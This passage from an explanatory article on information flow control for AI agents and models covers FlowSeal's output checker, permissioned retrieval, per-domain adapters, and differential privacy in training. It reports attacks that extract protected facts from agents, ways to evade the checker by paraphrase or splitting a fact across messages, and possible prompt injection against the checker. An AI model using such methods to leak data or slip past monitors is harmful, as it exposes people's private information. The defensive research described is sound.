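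FlowSeal was tested against people who try to get private facts from an agent through ordinary requests, for example by presenting disclosure as shared work. In some cases, the agent's choice of action reveals the fact, as in an implicit flow. Three new attacks of this kind extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the protected facts from an agent defended only by detailed instructions to obtain consent. Against FlowSeal, the same attacks extracted between 0.5% and 2.3%, and no attack tested extracted more than 3.3%.

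Replacing parts of FlowSeal shows how much the system depends on the checker. The leakage figures below are for one of the new attacks, and the harmless tasks require no protected facts.

| Version | Protected facts leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Checker always blocks | 1.3% | 0% |
| Checker always allows | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Calls not intercepted | 28.4% | 81.2% |

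Without a working checker, the system is either useless or leaks about a quarter of the protected facts. The best of the other defences completed 75.9% of the harmless tasks, so FlowSeal appears to give up little usefulness on those tasks, but they don't measure whether people can still share private information when they are supposed to. In a test where the owner would consent if asked, FlowSeal's agent shared only 32.7% of the facts requested, while agents with other defences shared between 61.0% and 85.6%. Shim and colleagues attribute the gap to FlowSeal's agent asking for consent less often.

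They also report that the checker can miss paraphrases and warn that someone could split a fact across several messages that each look harmless. Splitting a fact this way is another instance of the inference problem, and a checker that examines one message at a time is poorly suited to catching it.

### Dividing the work between code and a model

The rule for the salary file suggests how to divide the work between code and a model. Code can establish who the recipient is and whether the payroll officer notified Nadia, and it can ensure that every message is checked before it leaves. Its decisions are repeatable, and an auditor can trace a wrong one to a particular rule or label. A model is needed only to judge whether the message reveals her salary. A list of forbidden strings would miss the sentence about her manager, but a model given both the salary file and the note would probably catch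 it.

A model is still an unreliable judge. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' judgements about privacy diverge from people's as settings become richer, and change with how a scenario is presented. Asking the checker a narrow question and withholding the conversation from it should reduce this problem. However, the checker has to read the outgoing text, which an attacker may have influenced. Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of their study, so their results don't show whether instructions hidden in a message could make the checker approve it.

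For a note to the team, a checker that catches nearly every leak may be good enough, especially if Nadia can approve doubtful cases. If a single disclosure would do serious harm, it is safer to write the note in a conversation that has never contained the salary file, although the assistant could then say much less about the budget.

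## Can access rules apply to what a model learned in training?

Keeping the salary file out of a conversation protects the salaries only if the model didn't learn them in training. Companies often fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on their own documents so that it learns their projects and vocabulary. If those documents included the salary file, the model might reveal Nadia's salary even if nothing secret was put into the conversation.

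A model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers it uses to turn a context into probabilities for the next token. Training software repeatedly takes a few documents, measures how badly the model predicts their text, and adjusts the weights slightly. Each adjustment depends on weights that earlier documents changed, so any document may influence any weight. The finished weights contain no record of which document shaped a particular answer.

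Training is a flow of information into the weights, so the weights need a label. If three documents have the permitted readers {A, B, C}, {B, C, D} and {C, D}, a model trained on all three gets the join of their labels, {C}. Only C may then use the model, even for questions unrelated to the documents. For a model trained on thousands of restricted files, there may be nobody with clearance for all of them.

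*Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) describes a dilemma for a company that trains a programming assistant on its own code. Training on every repository may let employees see code from projects closed to them, but training only on code that everyone may read makes the assistant less useful.

### Checking permissions before retrieval

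The company can avoid the problem by training only on data that everyone may see and keeping restricted documents in a database. When a user makes a request, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, group records into security domains, each containing records that require the same credentials. If S_u is the set of domains that user u may read, the search may return a passage c only if

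domain(c) ∈ S_u.

This is an ordinary access-control predicate. The weights contain no restricted data, so such data can reach the answer only through the prompt, where labels can track it.

The program has to check permissions before it searches, so that it searches only the files the user may read. If it instead picks the ten best matches from all the company's files and then removes the restricted ones, an employee who searches for "redundancies in Leeds" and gets three results can infer that seven restricted documents match.

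Retrieval also makes permissions easy to change, because a new rule applies from the next search. But Tiwari and colleagues point out that long prompts make each request more expensive, and that fine-tuning is better for learning a writing style or drawing on a large body of text. They expect companies to need both methods. Models can now handle much longer prompts, so retrieval can probably replace fine-tuning in more cases than it could in 2023.

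### A separate module for each domain

For companies that do want to train on restricted data, Tiwari and colleagues extend noninterference to training. Let D and D′ be two training sets that are identical in every domain a user may access, and possibly different elsewhere. Write this as D =_a D′, where a is the user's access policy. Let M_D(a, x) be the probabilities of all possible outputs when a model trained on D receives the request x. The requirement is:

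for all requests x, if D =_a D′ then M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x).

This is a two-run property in which each run includes the training. Changing the salaries in the salary file before training must not change the probability of any answer given to a user without access to that file.

Their design starts with a model trained on public data and freezes its weights. For each domain, it adds a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and trains the adapter only on that domain's documents. When a request arrives, a program called the gate chooses the most relevant adapters among those the user may access, normally three. The system runs the model with each adapter and averages the predictions, giving more weight to adapters that predicted the preceding text well. Suppose there are two adapters, and one gave that text three times the probability that the other did. Their weights are 0.75 and 0.25.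 If they give the next token probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the combined probability is

0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.325.

The gate can leak information even if it never activates a forbidden adapter. Developers of other modular models usually train the gate on all the data, so its choices may depend on restricted documents. *SEQR* (2025) rules out such training across protected collections for this reason. Tiwari and colleagues instead convert the user's text and each domain into lists of numbers, and compare the text only with the permitted domains.

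They also offer a faster gate, which groups similar domains into clusters and searches only the closest cluster. It forms the clusters from all domains, including forbidden ones, then calculates each cluster's centre from the permitted ones. Rewriting a forbidden domain could therefore move two permitted domains into different clusters and change which adapters the gate chooses. This appears to violate their definition, although the leak would probably be small. The slower gate avoids the problem, and they found it fast enough for tens of thousands of domains.

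They tested the design on two older models, GPT-2 and OPT. The domains were 50 Reddit forums for GPT-2 and 79 code repositories for OPT. The table shows how much each method reduced perplexity compared with a model trained only on public data. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so a larger reduction is better.

| Method | Reddit | Code |
|---|---|---|
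| Adapters, all domains permitted | 38% | 44% to 62% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all domains, no access control | 48% | about 75% |

When only one Reddit forum was permitted, the average reduction was 11.5%, largely because a randomly chosen forum seldom matches the text. The design increased response times by at most 1.9%, but this required running three adapters in parallel on separate processors. Merging the chosen adapters into one would remove the need for separate processors, but it lowered the best improvement on Reddit from 38% to 29%.

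The guarantee covers the person who makes the request. If C forwards an answer to B, the answer needs a label like any other text. A strict label would also account for the gate's choice, as with the screener in RTBAS, and would therefore include every domain that C may access.

### Users with access to several domains

Jayaraman and colleagues, most of them at Oracle, tested three ways to serve somebody with access to several domains:

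- **Activate:** run the adapters for all permitted domains together and average their effects inside the model.
- **Merge:** combine the weights of those adapters into a single adapter in advance.
- **Union:** train a new adapter on the combined documents.

Activate worked very badly with more than two domains because the adapters interfered with each other. Merge lost quality more gradually, and Union worked best. But Union needs an adapter for every combination of domains that some user has, and ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real companies to need far fewer, but say that none of their methods suits deep hierarchies of domains with arbitrary overlaps.

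They prove that, if the system identifies the user correctly, each answer uses only the public weights and the adapters assigned to the user's domains. An auditor can then check the software for mistakes by asking the same questions with and without access to a domain. The table shows the difference in the share of exactly correct answers when a user has two domains. The questions come from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on ten subjects.

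| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Activate | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Merge | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Union | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Jayaraman and colleagues consider a difference above 0.2 enough to infer that access control is working, but a system with a large difference can still have a serious leak. If a faulty system answered 90% of restricted questions correctly for authorised users and 30% for everyone else, the difference would be 0.6, slightly more than Union achieved with Llama. An auditor should also compare the answers given to unauthorised users with those of a model that was never trained on the restricted domain. If the unauthorised users get more correct answers than that model gives, restricted information has leaked.

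A small difference doesn't prove a leak either, since the adapters may simply have taught the model little. The auditors' second test uses the model's token probabilities to identify which domain's adapter is active. It was almost perfect on most of the data, including cases where the difference in correct answers was small. *PermDoRA* (2026), a study of interference between adapters, reports weaker results on three SimpleQA subjects, with an average difference in usefulness of 0.12 and an identification score of 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5.

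Another recent system makes access depend on a secret key. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), a request with the correct key goes to an adapter trained on the private data, and any other request goes to a "defended" adapter. The two adapters and the gate increase the number of weights by only 0.79% to 1.34%. The gate was trained without the private documents and routed requests correctly in every test. But the paper claims only that the defended adapter substantially reduces the extraction of personal data, which is weaker than noninterference.

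### Training one model to refuse

Other researchers put all the knowledge in one model and make its answers depend on the user's permissions. *sudoLLM*, by Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, subtly changes each request depending on who sent it, and trains the model to give sensitive answers only when the changes indicate an authorised user. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains a model to reason about the user's permissions before it answers. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) needs no extra training. It steers the model towards answers the user's permissions allow by changing the model's internal signals as it runs.

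These methods could support finer distinctions than a separate adapter for each domain, but they give no comparable guarantee, because the restricted documents have already influenced the weights that produce everyone's answers. A different salary file would have produced different weights, which might have changed the probability of any answer to an unauthorised user. The model may refuse every direct question about salaries and still reveal a salary when someone words the request unexpectedly. Jayaraman and colleagues tested a simpler version, which uses prompt instructions to specify what the model should withhold, and found it ineffective.

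The paper on steering internal signals objects that nobody can cleanly separate restricted knowledge from a model's general abilities without making the model worse. This is a good objection to dividing up a model that has already learned from everything, but a weaker one to Tiwari and colleagues' design, which keeps the domains apart from the start. But their adapters improved the model less than unrestricted fine-tuning did.

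### Limiting the influence of each record

Differential privacy, which can protect salary averages by adding noise, also applies to training. The training software typically limits how far each record can move the weights and adds random noise to every adjustment. Let M(D) be the result of training on D, including any answers the model gives. Training is ε-differentially private if, for all training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set of results O,

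Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O].

Like noninterference, this compares two runs. When ε = 0, the factor e^ε is 1, so the first probability can't exceed the second. The same bound holds with D and D′ swapped, so the two probabilities are equal. Changing one record therefore doesn't change the distribution of results, which is probabilistic noninterference with that record as the secret.

Differential privacy with ε = 0 requires that changing one record leave the distribution of training results unchanged. Changing one record at a time can turn any training set into any other of the same size, so all of them would have to give the same distribution, and the model could learn nothing from its data. Useful training needs a larger ε. Separate adapters can satisfy exact noninterference and still be useful, because each user's answers may depend on the domains that user is allowed to read.

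At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. If a model would give a particular answer 10% of the time with one version of Nadia's record, it may give that answer between 3.7% and 27% of the time with another version. If an attacker thinks her salary is equally likely to be 90,000 or 110,000, and only one record mentions it, the model's answers can raise the attacker's confidence in the correct figure from 50% to at most 73%.

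The guarantee weakens quickly if several records repeat the fact. Changing Nadia's salary in k records takes k steps, and each step may multiply the probability by e^ε, so the total factor can reach e^(kε). For ε = 1, the limits are:

| Records that give her salary | Largest factor | Attacker's highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

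These are upper limits, and the actual leak may be much smaller. But with ten records, the guarantee no longer rules out near certainty. To give all ten the protection that one record had, the company would need to set ε to 0.1, which requires more noise. Tiwari and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning GPT-2 with ε = 8 for single records reduced accuracy by 1% to 40%. Each of their Reddit domains contains between 3,000 and 900,000 records, so protecting a whole domain this way would reduce accuracy far more.

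Differential privacy also restricts what authorised users can learn. Noise that hides Nadia's salary from the team also hides it from the payroll office. Jayaraman and colleagues reject differential privacy for access control partly because its guarantee is only probabilistic. They also want the model's answers to differ as much as possible between people with different permissions, whereas differential privacy makes the results as similar as possible.

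Tiwari and colleagues suggest a compromise that applies the inequality only to domains the user may not access, treating all the data in them as one unit. At ε = 0, this is their original definition. A larger ε would let a user benefit slightly from forbidden domains when no permitted domain is relevant, but they leave designing such a system to future work. They consider ordinary differential privacy more suitable when each of millions of people has a separate domain, because training an adapter for every person would be too expensive.
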